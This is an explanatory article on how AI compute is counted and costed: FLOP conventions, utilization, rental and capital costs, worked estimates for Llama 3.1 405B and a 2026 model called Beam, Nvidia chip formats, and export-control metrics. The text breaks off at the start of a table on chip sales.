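# How AI compute spending is measured and forecast

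## What is counted: operations, chips and dollars

AI compute is the arithmetic that computer chips perform to build and run artificial intelligence systems. Most of it runs on specialized processors, which companies buy or rent by the thousand. People measure it by the number of arithmetic operations or by the money spent on them. Developers report how many operations went into a model, and some proposed safety rules apply only above a certain number of operations. Investors watch what cloud companies spend on the machines. Both kinds of figure depend on choices that often go unstated, so even honest accounts of the same machines can differ several-fold.

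A language model is in effect a very large formula with adjustable numbers called parameters. It takes in and produces text as tokens, which are often words or parts of words. In training, the developer sets the parameters by running text through the model, comparing its predictions with the real text, adjusting the parameters slightly and repeating this many times. A common rule of thumb is that training takes six operations per parameter per token. Inference means running the trained model to produce output. A single user request costs very little compared with training, but Desislavov, Martínez-Plumed and Hernández-Orallo (2021) argued in *Compute and Energy Consumption Trends in Deep Learning Inference* that inference costs more than training once a system is in service, because the requests keep coming.

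### Operations and speeds

A FLOP is one floating-point operation, such as adding or multiplying two numbers that a computer stores in a form of scientific notation. FLOP/s, floating-point operations per second, is a measure of speed. A machine that runs at 10¹⁵ FLOP/s for 1,000 seconds performs 10¹⁸ FLOP.

Much writing about AI uses the abbreviations "FLOPs" and "FLOPS", which differ by one capital letter and sound identical. Desislavov and colleagues use FLOPS for speed and FLOPs for quantity, and note that many computer vision papers use both for quantity. A forum post, *Avoid the abbreviation “FLOPs”*, proposed the unambiguous pair FLOP and FLOP/s, and one reader asked for an example of real confusion. The reply described a chat message that compared the human brain with the training of GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, and gave both figures in "flops". The person who questioned the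 message never got a clear answer about which figure was a speed and which was a total. Another commenter reasoned that a figure of 10²³ for GPT-3 had to be a total, because the fastest supercomputer of the time ran at about 10¹⁸ FLOP/s.

A subtler problem is what counts as one operation. Nearly all the arithmetic in a neural network consists of multiplying pairs of numbers and adding up the products. For example, the dot product of (2, 3, 4) and (5, 6, 7) is 2×5 + 3×6 + 4×7 = 56. Computing it with a running total that starts at zero takes three multiplications and three additions. One multiplication followed by one addition is a multiply-accumulate, or MAC, so this calculation takes three MACs, or six FLOP. Strictly, the first addition (to zero) is unnecessary, but over thousands of pairs it makes no difference. The University of Texas at Austin's *Unit 1.5.3 Counting flops* gives the general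 rule that *n* pairs take 2*n* operations.

Many chips, however, perform the multiplication and the addition as a single instruction, a fused multiply-add, which can be counted as one operation or two. In Walking Randomly's *Fused Multiply Add (FMA)* (2013), a blogger describes arguing with a colleague over this after their peak speeds for the same device differed by a factor of two. The 1981 users' guide to MATLAB, a program for matrix calculations, counted a multiplication and its addition together as one flop, while the 1989 edition of the textbook *Matrix Computations* counted them as two.

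Chip makers count a multiply-add as two operations. Nvidia, the dominant maker of AI chips, defines a processor's peak speed as its number of cores times its clock frequency times two, where the two stands for the fused multiply-add, according to a passage quoted in Epoch AI's *Estimating training compute of deep learning models*. Researchers on image recognition have mostly counted a multiply-add as one operation. *Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2015), which introduced a family of image classifiers, gives 3.8 billion "FLOPs" per image for the 50-layer version, ResNet-50, and explains that these are multiply-adds. *Models and pre-trained weights*, the model catalogue of the widely used programming library PyTorch, lists 4.09 "GFLOPS" for ResNet-50. The abbreviation usually means billions of operations per second, but here it means billions of operations.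 *MLPerf Inference Benchmark* (Reddi, Cheng and colleagues, 2019), which describes an industry-wide hardware test, gives 8.2 billion operations for the same model, about twice PyTorch's figure.

Doubling PyTorch's number gives almost exactly MLPerf's. The smaller gap, between 3.8 and 4.09, probably comes from differences between versions of ResNet-50, since Reddi and colleagues warn that several subtly different ones are in circulation. Desislavov and colleagues doubled the figures they took from vision papers, which gave them 7.6 billion for the original ResNet-50. Dividing a chip's stated speed by PyTorch's figure without doubling it first gives twice as many images per second as the chip could process even in theory.

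The two conventions have coexisted for years. *A Highly Effective Low-Rank Compression of Deep Neural Networks with Modified Beam-Search* (2021) reports no clear consensus and counts a multiply-add as one operation. Work on large language models generally counts it as two, as does *Estimation*, the rulebook for a public database of AI models kept by the research organization Epoch AI.

Researchers who agree on a convention can still make mistakes. *Towards Reliable Scaling Laws for Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) had to recompute the training compute of some of its runs because a counting tool had left out the attention products, the multiplications that relate different parts of a model's input to one another. *SLDBench v2* (2026), a benchmark assembled from existing datasets, records a column labeled "cost_flops" whose entries turned out to be parameter counts.

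### Number formats, peak throughput and utilization

A number format sets how many bits a chip uses to store each number. More bits give more precision, but operations on fewer bits need fewer transistors, so a chip can perform more of them each second. According to *Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds* (2026), the traditional standard is 32 bits and modern processors also handle 16, 8 and 4, though a model's quality suffers as precision falls. Developers therefore mix formats and use more bits where precision matters most. A total in FLOP usually ignores these differences. An *Issue Brief* from the Frontier Model Forum, an association of large AI developers, recommends counting all operations equally regardless of precision, on the grounds that a model's capabilities depend mainly on the number of operations. This rule is reasonable for measuring capability but poor for measuring cost,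 because an 8-bit operation takes up less of a chip's time than a 16-bit one. In supercomputing, a FLOP customarily means a double-precision (64-bit) operation. HPCwire's *ExaFLOPS; You Keep Using That Word* calculates that a Chinese plan to add about 10²⁰ FLOP/s of capacity would cost roughly $30 billion at the price per FLOP/s of El Capitan, an American supercomputer. The figure made no sense to the writer, and one possible explanation was that the planners meant lower-precision operations.

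Peak throughput is the highest speed that a chip's maker states for a given number format. It is calculated by assuming that every arithmetic unit is busy on every clock cycle. For Nvidia's H100, a common reference chip, the 16-bit peak is 989 × 10¹² FLOP/s. A chip-hour is one chip used or reserved for one hour. *FLOP, FLOPs, FLOPS, IsoFLOP* (2026), a guide to compute accounting, multiplies the H100's peak by 3,600 seconds to get a maximum of about 3.56 × 10¹⁸ FLOP per chip-hour.

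No real job reaches peak throughput, because chips have to wait for data from memory or other chips, and some work does not divide evenly among them. Utilization is the share of peak throughput that a job achieves, and Epoch AI puts it at around 30 to 50 percent for large training runs. Utilization normally counts only the operations that the model requires. Developers often discard intermediate results to save memory and compute them again later. This repeated work does not improve the model, so the Frontier Model Forum leaves it out of training compute as well.

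Utilization also depends on which peak speed is used as the ceiling. *CCL-Bench 1.0* (2026), a benchmark of AI infrastructure, divides by the 16-bit peak, which would overstate the utilization of a job that ran partly in 8 bits. A chip with a higher peak can also do more work at a lower utilization. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) reports a utilization of 21 percent in steady running, or 18 percent when the average includes the warm-up after restarts. The chips were Nvidia B300s with a 16-bit peak of 2,250 × 10¹² FLOP/s, and 21 percent of that is more than an H100 delivers at 40 percent.

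Multiplying the number of chips by the time they ran, their peak throughput and their utilization gives an estimate of operations. OpenAI disclosed that it had trained iGPT-L, one version of its early image generator Image GPT, for roughly 2,500 days of chip time on Nvidia's V100. Epoch AI multiplied that by a peak of 125 × 10¹² FLOP/s and a utilization of 30 percent to get 8.1 × 10²¹ FLOP. OpenAI had provided only the chip time, so Epoch AI assumed the utilization, and it assumed 16-bit precision based on the date and the size of the company. For MedBERT, whose developers gave the chip and the training time but not the arithmetic precision, Epoch AI estimates that the missing details could change the answer by a factor of four.

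### Following a dollar

Adding together the different measures of spending on a chip would count much the same dollar several times. Suppose a cloud company, which owns data centers and rents out computing, spends a dollar on an H100 chip. That dollar is revenue for the chip's seller and capital expenditure for the cloud company, meaning money spent in a period on long-lived assets such as chips, buildings and power equipment. The cloud company spreads the dollar over the years it expects to use the chip, and the part assigned to one year or one job is the amortized cost. It hopes to recover the dollar by renting the chip to an AI developer by the chip-hour. The developer may also have promised that rent years ahead in a purchase commitment, a contract to pay for computing capacity in future periods.

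Estimates of the H100's purchase price vary. In July 2026 Spheron's *NVIDIA H100 GPU Price 2026* (2026) put a single card at $25,000 to $35,000. Fluence's *NVIDIA H100 Deep Dive* gives $35,000 to $40,000 for the SXM variant and $400,000 or more for a complete eight-chip machine, or at least $50,000 a chip. Both companies rent out computing and have an interest in making ownership look expensive, but a working system does cost more per chip than the chip alone.

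Rents vary more. Narahari's *H100 Rental Price in September 2026* (2026) gives about $2 to $12 per chip-hour for on-demand rental, a range that covers quite different products. Amazon's prepaid blocks of capacity cost $5.97 per chip-hour, according to the October 2026 update of IntuitionLabs' *H100 Rental Prices Compared* (2025). Rents also change over time. According to SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage*, the rate on one-year contracts for the same chip rose from $1.70 in October 2025 to $2.35 by March 2026.

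A hypothetical cluster shows how much the measures differ. A cloud company buys 1,000 H100s at $30,000 each and spends another $30 million on servers, networking, the building and its power supply. The company expects everything to last five years, which is a simplification because buildings outlast chips and accountants disagree about how long chips last. A developer then rents the whole cluster for 30 days, or 720,000 chip-hours, at $2.50 per chip-hour, and trains one model on it.

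| Measure | What it covers | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Price of the chips | 1,000 chips, nothing around them | $30 million |
| Capital expenditure | Chips, servers, network, building, power supply | $60 million |
| Amortized cost, one year | One fifth of the capital expenditure | $12 million |
| Amortized cost, one training run | 30 days out of five years | $1.0 million |
| Rent, one training run | 720,000 chip-hours at $2.50 | $1.8 million |
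| Purchase commitment | The whole cluster for three years at $2.50 | $65.7 million |

The last row assumes that the developer signs for three years instead of 30 days. Its total exceeds the cost of building the cluster because rent also covers electricity, staff, idle time and profit, which capital expenditure excludes. All six amounts are correct. A reporter who wanted the cost of the model could justify either $1.0 million or $1.8 million, and the second figure could be anywhere from $1.4 million to $8.6 million with the rents in Narahari's range. Calling it a $60 million model would be wrong because the cluster can be used for nearly five more years.

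The same rent can also buy different amounts of computation. The 30-day run performs about 1.0 × 10²⁴ FLOP at 40 percent utilization and half that at 20 percent.

All of this concerns the final training run, which produced the released model. Developers also run experiments, generate data and abandon runs that fail. Research compute includes all of that work as well as the final run. If the developer had used twice as many chip-hours on the other work as on the final run, renting the chips for research compute would cost $5.4 million, three times as much as for the final run alone. The Frontier Model Forum recommends leaving discarded versions out of a model's training compute, and Epoch AI leaves out trial runs, partly because developers seldom report them.

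Before comparing two compute figures, then, it is worth asking of each:

- Which operations does it count? Is a multiply-accumulate one or two, and does the total include repeated work?
- Which number format lies behind the peak throughput, and did someone measure the utilization or assume it?
- Which stage of development does it cover: the final training run, all research, or inference?
- Whose price is it: the chip maker's, the owner's or the renter's?
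- Which period does it cover: one run, one year, or the life of a machine or a contract?

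## Llama 3.1 405B: one training run counted in two ways

Llama 3.1 405B, a language model that Meta released in July 2024, is a good test case because Meta published its number of parameters, its number of training tokens and the chip-hours used to train it. The first two figures give one estimate of training compute and the third gives another, so the two can be checked against each other.

Few developers make such a check possible. *What Carries Forward?* (Islam and Zaman, 2026) audited 41 releases of models with downloadable weights, using criteria from the Foundation Model Transparency Index, a Stanford scorecard for AI developers. Only two releases met the criterion for disclosing the compute of the final training run. When the audit compared releases with their predecessors, the newer one lost credit on a compute criterion ten times and gained it six times. Even OLMo 3, from an unusually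 well-documented family, lost the credit for final-training compute that OLMo 2 had earned. The criterion is strict, and some reports that gave chip-hours or a compute budget failed it because they lacked enough detail about the method or the stage of training. Islam and Zaman also note that the 2025 edition of the index, which scores whole companies, found that openness had declined again and that gaps on data and compute persisted. For OpenAI's GPT-4, Epoch AI has to rely on secondhand reports.

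### Counting the operations

Llama is a transformer, the standard design for language models. A transformer turns each token into a list of numbers and passes the list through a series of layers, which mostly multiply it by large tables of parameters. Each parameter is used in one multiplication and one addition per token, so a model with N parameters performs about 2N FLOP per token. This computation is called the forward pass, and it takes the same amount of compute in training as in inference.

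Training also needs a backward pass, which works out how each parameter contributed to the error in the prediction. Take a tiny layer with three inputs, two outputs and six parameters:

- The forward pass performs six multiply-accumulates, or 12 FLOP.
- The backward pass starts with an error for each of the two outputs. It multiplies each error by each input, which shows how to adjust the six parameters, and adds the results to running totals. This takes another 12 FLOP.
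- The backward pass also multiplies the errors by the parameters to find the errors in the three inputs, which the layer before needs for its own calculation. This takes 12 FLOP more.

The total is 36 FLOP for six parameters, or six FLOP per parameter, with two in the forward pass and four in the backward pass. Adjusting the parameters also takes some arithmetic, but only once per batch, and Llama's batches grew to 16 million tokens.

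Multiplying by the number of training tokens, D, gives the usual rule for training compute, C = 6ND. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, used it to study how performance improves with scale. According to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta's technical paper, the model has 405 billion parameters and trained on 15.6 trillion tokens:

6 × (405 × 10⁹) × (15.6 × 10¹²) ≈ 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP

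The paper gives the same total, 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP, but this is weak confirmation because Meta very likely used the same rule. The chip-hours are better evidence.

### Counting from the hardware

The second method multiplies chip time by peak throughput and utilization. Meta's model card, as reproduced in Microsoft's online catalogue, lists 30.84 million H100-hours for the 405B model. That is equivalent to 78 days on 16,384 chips, about the most that Meta used at once. At the H100's 16-bit peak, the chips would have performed:

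(30.84 × 10⁶ hours) × (3,600 seconds) × (989 × 10¹² FLOP/s) ≈ 1.1 × 10²⁶ FLOP

The operation count is 35 percent of this, so the two methods agree if the chips averaged 35 percent utilization. Some percentage will always make the two counts match, so the agreement is meaningful only if 35 percent is plausible. It is close to the utilization Meta measured, which was 43 percent on 8,192 chips, 41 percent on 16,384 chips and 38 percent in the stage with the longest inputs. Those percentages are relative to the H100's 16-bit peak. Nvidia lists the chip's 8-bit peak as 1,979 × 10¹² FLOP/s, and relative to that, utilization for the same run would be about 17 percent.

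Interruptions explain part of the gap between 35 percent and Meta's 38 to 43 percent. Meta measured utilization while the job was running, but the chip-hours presumably include downtime. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* reports 466 interruptions in one 54-day period. Only 47 were planned, and most of the rest came from confirmed or suspected hardware faults. A single failed chip could force the whole job to restart. Meta still spent more than 90 percent of the elapsed time on useful training. If the share was just over 90 percent, the chips averaged about 38 percent utilization during that time.

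The rest of the gap probably comes from operations that 6ND leaves out, chiefly in attention, which relates each token to the tokens before it. 6ND counts the parameters used in attention but not the comparisons between tokens, which use no parameters. In each layer, one comparison takes about 2*d* FLOP, where *d* is the length of the list of numbers that represents a token, and using the result takes another 2*d*. In a text of *n* tokens, the average token has about *n*/2 tokens before it, so attention adds roughly 2*nd* FLOP per token per layer to the forward pass. Kaplan and colleagues give the same term but drop it because it was small for their models. As a share of 2N, this term is about *n*/(12*d*) in a transformer of standard proportions.

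Llama's *d* is 16,384. Most of its training used sequences of 8,192 tokens, for which attention adds about 4 percent to 6ND. At 131,072 tokens, the longest input the model accepts, it would add 67 percent. The total also depends on the counting convention. Nvidia's benchmarking instructions for the same model give 2.17 × 10¹⁶ FLOP per 8,192-token sequence, 9 percent more than 6ND. Counting every pair of tokens, including those in which the second token comes later and the model ignores it, gives roughly that figure.

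Meta also trained the model on about 800 billion tokens while lengthening the inputs in six steps. These tokens appear to be in addition to the 15.6 trillion, and by the 6ND rule they add 5 percent. Including them and the 4 percent for attention raises the implied utilization from 35 to about 38 percent. Allowing for 5 to 10 percent of lost time then gives 40 to 42 percent, in the middle of Meta's range. The match is less certain than it looks, because it assumes that Meta counted attention in its own measurements and that the chip-hours cover only this training. The model card defines the chip-hours only as the total GPU time required for training each model. Still, known omissions can explain the difference between the two counts.

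### Which parameters to count

A language model begins with an embedding table, which stores a list of numbers for every token in its vocabulary. Looking up a list takes no arithmetic, so these parameters arguably do not belong in 6ND. But at the other end of the model, turning the final list into a prediction requires multiplying it by a table of the same size. *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws* (2024) points out that Kaplan and colleagues left embeddings out of the formula, while the 2022 study known as Chinchilla counted all parameters.

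Whether to count embedding parameters hardly matters for Llama 3.1 405B, where a table for 128,000 tokens holds about 2.1 billion parameters, or half a percent of the total. It matters a lot for small models. Epoch AI counted the operations layer by layer for the original 2017 transformer, which had 213 million parameters, and got 7.0 × 10¹⁸ FLOP. Applying 6ND to all the parameters gives 9.6 × 10¹⁸, which is 38 percent too high, while excluding the two lookup tables gives 6.8 × 10¹⁸. Leaving out both the embeddings and the arithmetic at the output also causes errors, and *Distillation Scaling Laws* (2025) warns that it can bias estimates for small models.

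A much larger error is possible with mixture-of-experts models. Llama 3.1 405B is a dense model, so every token passes through all its parameters. A mixture-of-experts model divides many of its layers into blocks called experts and sends each token through only a few of them. The experts that a token skips perform no operations for it, so N has to be the number of active parameters. *ÜberWeb* (2026), which tabulates 6ND totals for open models, lists Trinity Large with 400 billion parameters, 13 billion of them active, and 17 trillion training tokens. The active parameters give 1.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, about a twenty-ninth of the compute used for Llama 3.1 405B. Using all 400 billion would give 4.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP and make Trinity Large appear to have taken more compute than Llama 3.1 405B.

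Automated tools can make the same mistake. *CCL-Bench 1.0* uses active parameters in its utilization formula but substitutes total parameters when the active count is missing. If a model had 20 times as many total parameters as active ones, a true utilization of 20 percent would appear as 400 percent, which would be easy to notice.

### Operations required and operations performed

The 6ND rule counts only the operations that training requires, so it leaves out any recomputing of intermediate results that were discarded after the forward pass but are needed for the backward pass. Recomputing them for the whole model takes a second forward pass, which raises the total from 6N to 2N + 2N + 4N = 8N FLOP per token. *Efficient Parallelization Layouts for Large-Scale Distributed Model Training* (2023) quotes a training-time formula from Megatron-LM, a widely used training system, that has an 8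 where one would expect a 6, which a full second forward pass would explain.

The usual measure of utilization, model utilization (MFU), counts only the required operations, while hardware utilization counts every operation performed. With full recomputation, a run at 40 percent hardware utilization has only 30 percent model utilization. Multiplying chip-hours by the hardware figure would give a total a third higher than 6ND, even if every input were correct. The distinction matters little for Llama because Meta trained on 8,192-token sequences without this recomputation.

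### Default rates and error ranges

Most developers do not report utilization, so outsiders have to assume it, which is why Epoch AI prefers to count operations when it can. Its older guide recommends a default of 30 percent for large language models and 40 percent for other networks. Applying 30 percent to Llama's chip-hours gives 3.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which is 13 percent below the operation count. Applying 50 percent, the top of the typical range for large runs, gives 5.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which is 45 percent above the operation count.

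Epoch AI grades its estimates by how far off they could be, with ranges meant to hold 90 percent of the time:

| Grade | Error range | Typical basis |
|---|---|---|
| Confident | Within a factor of 3 | Reported figures, or only the utilization assumed |
| Likely | Within a factor of 10 | Further details missing, such as the number format |
| Speculative | Within a factor of 31 | Credible ranges for unreported training time and hardware |

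The GPT-4 estimate falls in the last group. The smaller Llama 3.1 models show why a factor of 3 is needed even when only the utilization is unknown. Meta lists 7.0 million H100-hours for the 70B model and 1.46 million for the 8B model, both trained on at least 15 trillion tokens. Using 15 trillion, the same calculation implies a utilization of only 25 percent for the 70B model and 14 percent for the 8B model. Assuming 50 percent for the 8B model would give 3.6 times the operation count, which is outside the range. Perhaps these runs were much less efficient, or perhaps their chip-hours include other work. Attention over 8,192 tokens adds too few operations to account for the difference.

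### The same check on a 2026 model

The same comparison is possible for Beam, a mixture-of-experts model that the developer Reflection described in November 2026. According to the *Beam Model Technical Report*, it has 501.3 billion parameters, of which 23.4 billion are active, and its main training stage took 21.9 days on 6,144 of Nvidia's GB300 chips.

| | Llama 3.1 405B | Beam |
|---|---|---|
| Active parameters | 405 billion | 23.4 billion |
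| Training tokens | 15.6 trillion | 23.8 trillion |
| Operations by 6ND | 3.8 × 10²⁵ | 3.3 × 10²⁴ |
| Chip-hours | 30.84 million | 3.2 million |
| 16-bit peak per chip, FLOP/s | 989 × 10¹² | 2,250 × 10¹² |
| Operations at full speed | 1.1 × 10²⁶ | 2.6 × 10²⁵ |
| Implied utilization | 35% | 13% |
| Reported utilization | 38–43% | 18–21% |

Reflection published enough to explain most of the difference between the 18 percent average and the implied 13 percent. The average accounts for slow running after restarts but not for lost time, and only 77 percent of the elapsed time went into steps that Reflection kept. The job recovered from failures 103 times, a typical restart took about an hour, and the cluster was used for something else for 1.7 days. Multiplying 18 percent by 77 percent gives 14 percent, about one percentage point above the implied figure.

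Epoch AI's default utilization rate of 30 percent would have put Beam's compute at 7.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP, more than twice the operation count but still within a factor of 3. A rate of 50 percent, the top of the typical range, would have given almost four times the operation count. Typical rates come from earlier models and chips, so counting operations is safer for a new model whenever its active parameters and training tokens are known.

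### Reinforcement learning

The 6ND rule describes pretraining, in which a model learns to predict existing text. In reinforcement learning, the model instead generates attempts at a task, a program or another model scores them, and training makes the successful kinds of attempt more likely. Generating a token takes a forward pass, and training on it takes a forward and a backward pass. *Do Small Language Models Learn to Negotiate?* (2026) accordingly uses:

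C ≈ 2N × (tokens generated) + 6N × (tokens trained on)

If the developer trains once on every token the model generates, the compute required is 8N per token. If three quarters of the attempts go unused, it is 14N per token trained on, because the model generates four tokens for each one used in training. *Training Foundation Models with a Single Algorithm* (2026) uses the same figures for compute per token and notes that two runs with equal numbers of reinforcement learning updates may have used different amounts of compute.

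Llama's final training stages already worked in a similar way, although Meta chose simpler methods than reinforcement learning. Meta typically had the model write 10 to 30 answers to a prompt and kept the best one. If the answers were equally long, generating them took 20N to 60N FLOP for each token kept, compared with 6N for training on it.

The formula still leaves out some of the computation used to train Beam. Its tasks required long exchanges with software tools, so the model had to process a lot of text that it had not written. The *Beam Model Technical Report* says the system reused stored results for more than 94 percent of this input, yet for much of the run the model processed more new input tokens than it generated. Each new input token also requires about 2N operations. A separate model judged some of the attempts, and the training chips recomputed all their intermediate results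 because the texts were so long.

Estimating from the hardware is no easier. Reinforcement learning used about 10,500 chips for about four weeks, or roughly 7 million chip-hours, more than twice as many as pretraining. For each chip that was training, between 3.9 and 5.4 were generating attempts. Chips that generate text one token at a time spend much of their time waiting for memory, so a typical pretraining utilization would be a poor guide to this mixture.

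Beam produced more than 100 million attempts, but estimating their compute also requires knowing their length. If they averaged 20,000 tokens and Reflection trained once on all of them, generation and training would together take 3.7 × 10²³ FLOP, or 11 percent of the pretraining total. At an average of 100,000 tokens, the share would be 56 percent. In both cases, reinforcement learning would take fewer FLOP than pretraining but more chip-hours.

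## Nvidia's H100 and its successors: comparing chips across number formats

The utilization figures for Llama and Beam depend on each chip's 16-bit peak, which for the H100 is 989 × 10¹² FLOP/s. Nvidia's product page instead lists a 16-bit speed of 1,979 × 10¹² FLOP/s and gives 989 × 10¹² for another format, though neither figure is a misprint.

### The H100 data sheet, line by line

The table lists speeds in trillions of operations per second for the H100 SXM, the version most large clusters use. The last column gives the speed for ordinary (dense) matrices.

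| Format on the data sheet | Bits per number | Listed speed | Dense speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| FP64 | 64 | 34 | 34 |
| FP64 Tensor Core | 64 | 67 | 67 |
| FP32 | 32 | 67 | 67 |
| TF32 Tensor Core | 32 stored, 19 used | 989 | 495 |
| BFLOAT16 and FP16 Tensor Core | 16 | 1,979 | 989 |
| FP8 and INT8 Tensor Core | 8 | 3,958 | 1,979 |

Tensor Cores are circuits that only multiply small matrices and add the results. The plain FP32 line describes the chip's general-purpose cores, which are far slower at this work. TF32 is a compromise in which the chip takes in 32-bit numbers but rounds them to 19 bits before multiplying. INT8 means 8-bit whole numbers. Operations on whole numbers are not floating-point operations, so Nvidia gives INT8 speed in TOPS (trillions of operations per second) instead of teraFLOPS.

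The listed speeds from TF32 down are twice the dense speeds because they assume sparsity, meaning that at least two weights (the parameters that the model multiplies by) in every group of four in a matrix are zero. The chip can then skip the multiplications by zero and finish in half the time, but the listed speed still counts the skipped operations. When it announced the chip, Nvidia (2022) listed both the dense and sparse speeds, with preliminary figures of 1,000 and 2,000 for 16 bits, and called the higher one "effective." Nvidia's current product page lists only the higher one, with an asterisk.

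A trained language model does not normally have zeros in this pattern. Its developer has to remove half the weights and then train the model further to recover the lost accuracy, so the dense column is the right one for nearly all large training runs. The doubling also makes the sheet easy to misread, because 1,979 is both the sparse 16-bit speed and the dense 8-bit speed.

Speed also depends on the version of the chip. Nvidia's data sheet lists 1,513 teraflops at 16 bits with sparsity for the H100 PCIe card, which fits an ordinary server slot. Without sparsity, the figure is about 757 teraflops, 24 percent less than for the SXM version.

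### Why fewer bits mean more speed

A floating-point number consists of a sign, an exponent that sets its scale, and a string of binary digits. The H100 supports two 8-bit floating-point formats. One uses four bits for the exponent and three for the digits. The other uses five and two, which gives it a wider range but coarser steps.

Multiplying by hand takes one small multiplication for every pair of digits, and a chip's circuits multiply in much the same way. An FP16 number has 11 significant binary digits, counting a leading 1 that isn't stored, so multiplying two of them takes 11 × 11 = 121 one-bit products. The more precise 8-bit format has four significant digits, so multiplying two of its numbers takes 16.

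An 8-bit multiplier could be about seven times smaller than a 16-bit one, yet the H100 is only twice as fast in 8 bits as in 16. The main reason is that memory and wiring carry a fixed number of bits per second, so 8-bit numbers reach the multipliers at only twice the rate of 16-bit numbers. The circuits that add up the products also do not shrink much, because they work at higher precision.

### What mixed-precision training keeps in more bits

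Low precision causes the most error in addition. Between 16 and 32, the finer 8-bit format can represent only even whole numbers. A running total of a hundred ones would therefore stop at 16, because 17 would round back down every time. The H100 avoids this by multiplying 8-bit numbers but keeping the running total in 16 or 32 bits.

Updating the parameters causes similar trouble. In bfloat16, a common 16-bit format, the next number above 1 is about 1.008. A training step that should raise a parameter from 1 to 1.001 would leave it at 1, even if repeated thousands of times. Developers therefore usually keep a 32-bit master copy of the parameters and make the low-precision copies from it.

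Training that uses several number formats is called mixed-precision training. Nvidia's software for the H100 chooses between 8 and 16 bits for each layer and rescales the numbers to fit the narrower range of the 8-bit format. "8-bit training" normally means that most multiplications take 8-bit inputs.

Epoch AI's public database *AI Chip Sales* measures chips by their 8-bit speed because Epoch believes major AI developers now widely use 8-bit formats for training as well as inference. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model from December 2024, is a well-documented early example of 8-bit training.

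There is less evidence for 4-bit training. A 4-bit number can take at most 16 values, so Nvidia's version, NVFP4, adds a shared scale factor for every 16 numbers. Nvidia researchers reported in 2025 that a 12-billion-parameter model trained on 10 trillion tokens, mostly in NVFP4 with some layers in 16 bits, did about as well as one trained in 8 bits. By the 6ND rule, that run took 7.2 × 10²³ FLOP, about one fiftieth of the compute for Llama 3.1 405B. Nvidia also has a commercial interest in the result because it sells chips that support the format. The result is good evidence that 4-bit training can work, but not that it works equally well at the largest scales.

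Epoch AI found that earlier number formats took three to four years to become widely adopted. Nvidia's first chips with 4-bit floating-point arithmetic shipped in late 2024, so on that schedule 4-bit training would become common around 2028. Until then, the 4-bit speed that buyers pay for will be useful mainly for inference.

### How much faster is each generation?

Nvidia has released two generations of chips since Hopper, the H100's generation. Blackwell includes the B200, which first shipped in late 2024, and the B300, from mid-2025. Rubin began shipping in 2026. Nvidia's specifications for its eight-chip servers are hard to compare because most of the Blackwell figures assume sparsity and most of the Rubin figures do not. The next table converts all figures to dense speed per chip, in trillions of operations per second. The Rubin figures are preliminary.

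| Format | H100 | B200 | B300 | Rubin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FP32, general-purpose cores | 67 | 75 | 75 | 130 |
| 16-bit | 989 | 2,250 | 2,250 | 4,000 |
| 8-bit floating-point | 1,979 | 4,500 | 4,500 | 17,500 |
| 8-bit whole numbers | 1,979 | 4,500 | about 190 | 250 |
| 4-bit floating-point | none | 9,000 | 13,500 | 35,000 |

Rubin is 4 times as fast as the H100 at 16 bits and almost 9 times as fast in 8-bit floating point. The ratio rises to 18 if Rubin's 4-bit speed is compared with the H100's 8-bit speed, and to 51 if Rubin's sparse 4-bit speed (50,000 trillion operations per second) is compared with the H100's dense 16-bit speed. For 8-bit whole numbers, Rubin runs at one-eighth of the H100's speed.

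The B300 is no faster than the B200 at 16 bits or in 8-bit floating point. It is 50% faster at 4 bits, but it lost nearly all of the B200's speed on 8-bit whole numbers and most of its speed at 64 bits. Nvidia presumably moved chip space from those two formats to 4-bit arithmetic, a sensible trade for language models but a poor one for weather simulation.

Some of the advertised gains also mix sparse and dense figures. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia launches Vera Rubin NVL72 AI supercomputer at CES* reports that Rubin has 5 times the inference performance of Blackwell and 3.5 times the training performance, both in 4 bits. The baseline is the GB200, a B200 packaged with an Nvidia processor and rated about 10 percent higher, at 10,000 dense teraflops. Rubin's training figure of 35,000 is also dense, so 3.5 is a fair ratio. Its inference figure of 50,000 is sparse, according to the footnotes in Nvidia's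 specifications. If both inference figures were sparse, the ratio would be 2.5.

At 4 bits, a chip's dense speed is not always half its sparse speed. The B300's sparse speed is 18,000 teraflops and its dense speed is 13,500, a ratio of 1.33, and Rubin's ratio is 1.43. Halving the number of bits does not always double the speed either. Rubin is more than four times as fast at 8 bits as at 16.

### Total processing performance

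US officials needed a measure that did not depend on the format when they wrote export controls on AI chips. They chose total processing performance, or TPP:

TPP = (operations per second, in trillions) × (bits per operation)

The rule counts a multiply-accumulate as two operations and uses dense speeds. For the H100:

- At 16 bits, 989 × 16 ≈ 15,800.
- At 8 bits, 1,979 × 8 ≈ 15,800.

The two results match because halving the number of bits doubles the H100's speed. They would differ for newer chips. The B300 scores 36,000 at 16 or 8 bits but 54,000 at 4 bits. Rubin scores 64,000 at 16 bits and 140,000 at 8 or 4. The rule uses the highest score, so improving only a chip's low-precision arithmetic makes it count as more powerful.

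The October 2023 version of the controls covered data-center chips with a TPP of 4,800 or more and some less powerful ones. Nvidia then designed the H20 for the Chinese market, with a TPP of 2,368, or 15 percent of the H100's. The US government blocked that chip too in April 2025.

For some Chinese chips, even the basic speeds are uncertain. Epoch AI collected three conflicting figures for the Siyuan 590, made by the Beijing company Cambricon. A reported speed of 512 trillion 8-bit operations per second implies a TPP of about 4,100, while a reported 16-bit speed of 345 trillion implies about 5,500. The investment firm Bernstein gives a TPP of 4,493. Only the 16-bit figure puts the chip above the 4,800 threshold.

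### From sales figures to H100-equivalents

The H100-equivalent is the usual common unit for adding up the world's AI chips. Epoch AI divides a chip's peak dense 8-bit speed by the H100's and multiplies by the number of chips. A B300 counts as 2.3 H100-equivalents, a Rubin as 8.8 and an H20 as 0.15. Using 16-bit speeds would leave the B300 unchanged but cut the Rubin to 4.0. The choice of number format has made little difference so far, but it will affect measured growth as Rubin chips enter the count.

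The number of chips is harder to establish than their speed, because few companies publish it. Epoch AI uses a different method for each designer:

| Designer | Main evidence | Main uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
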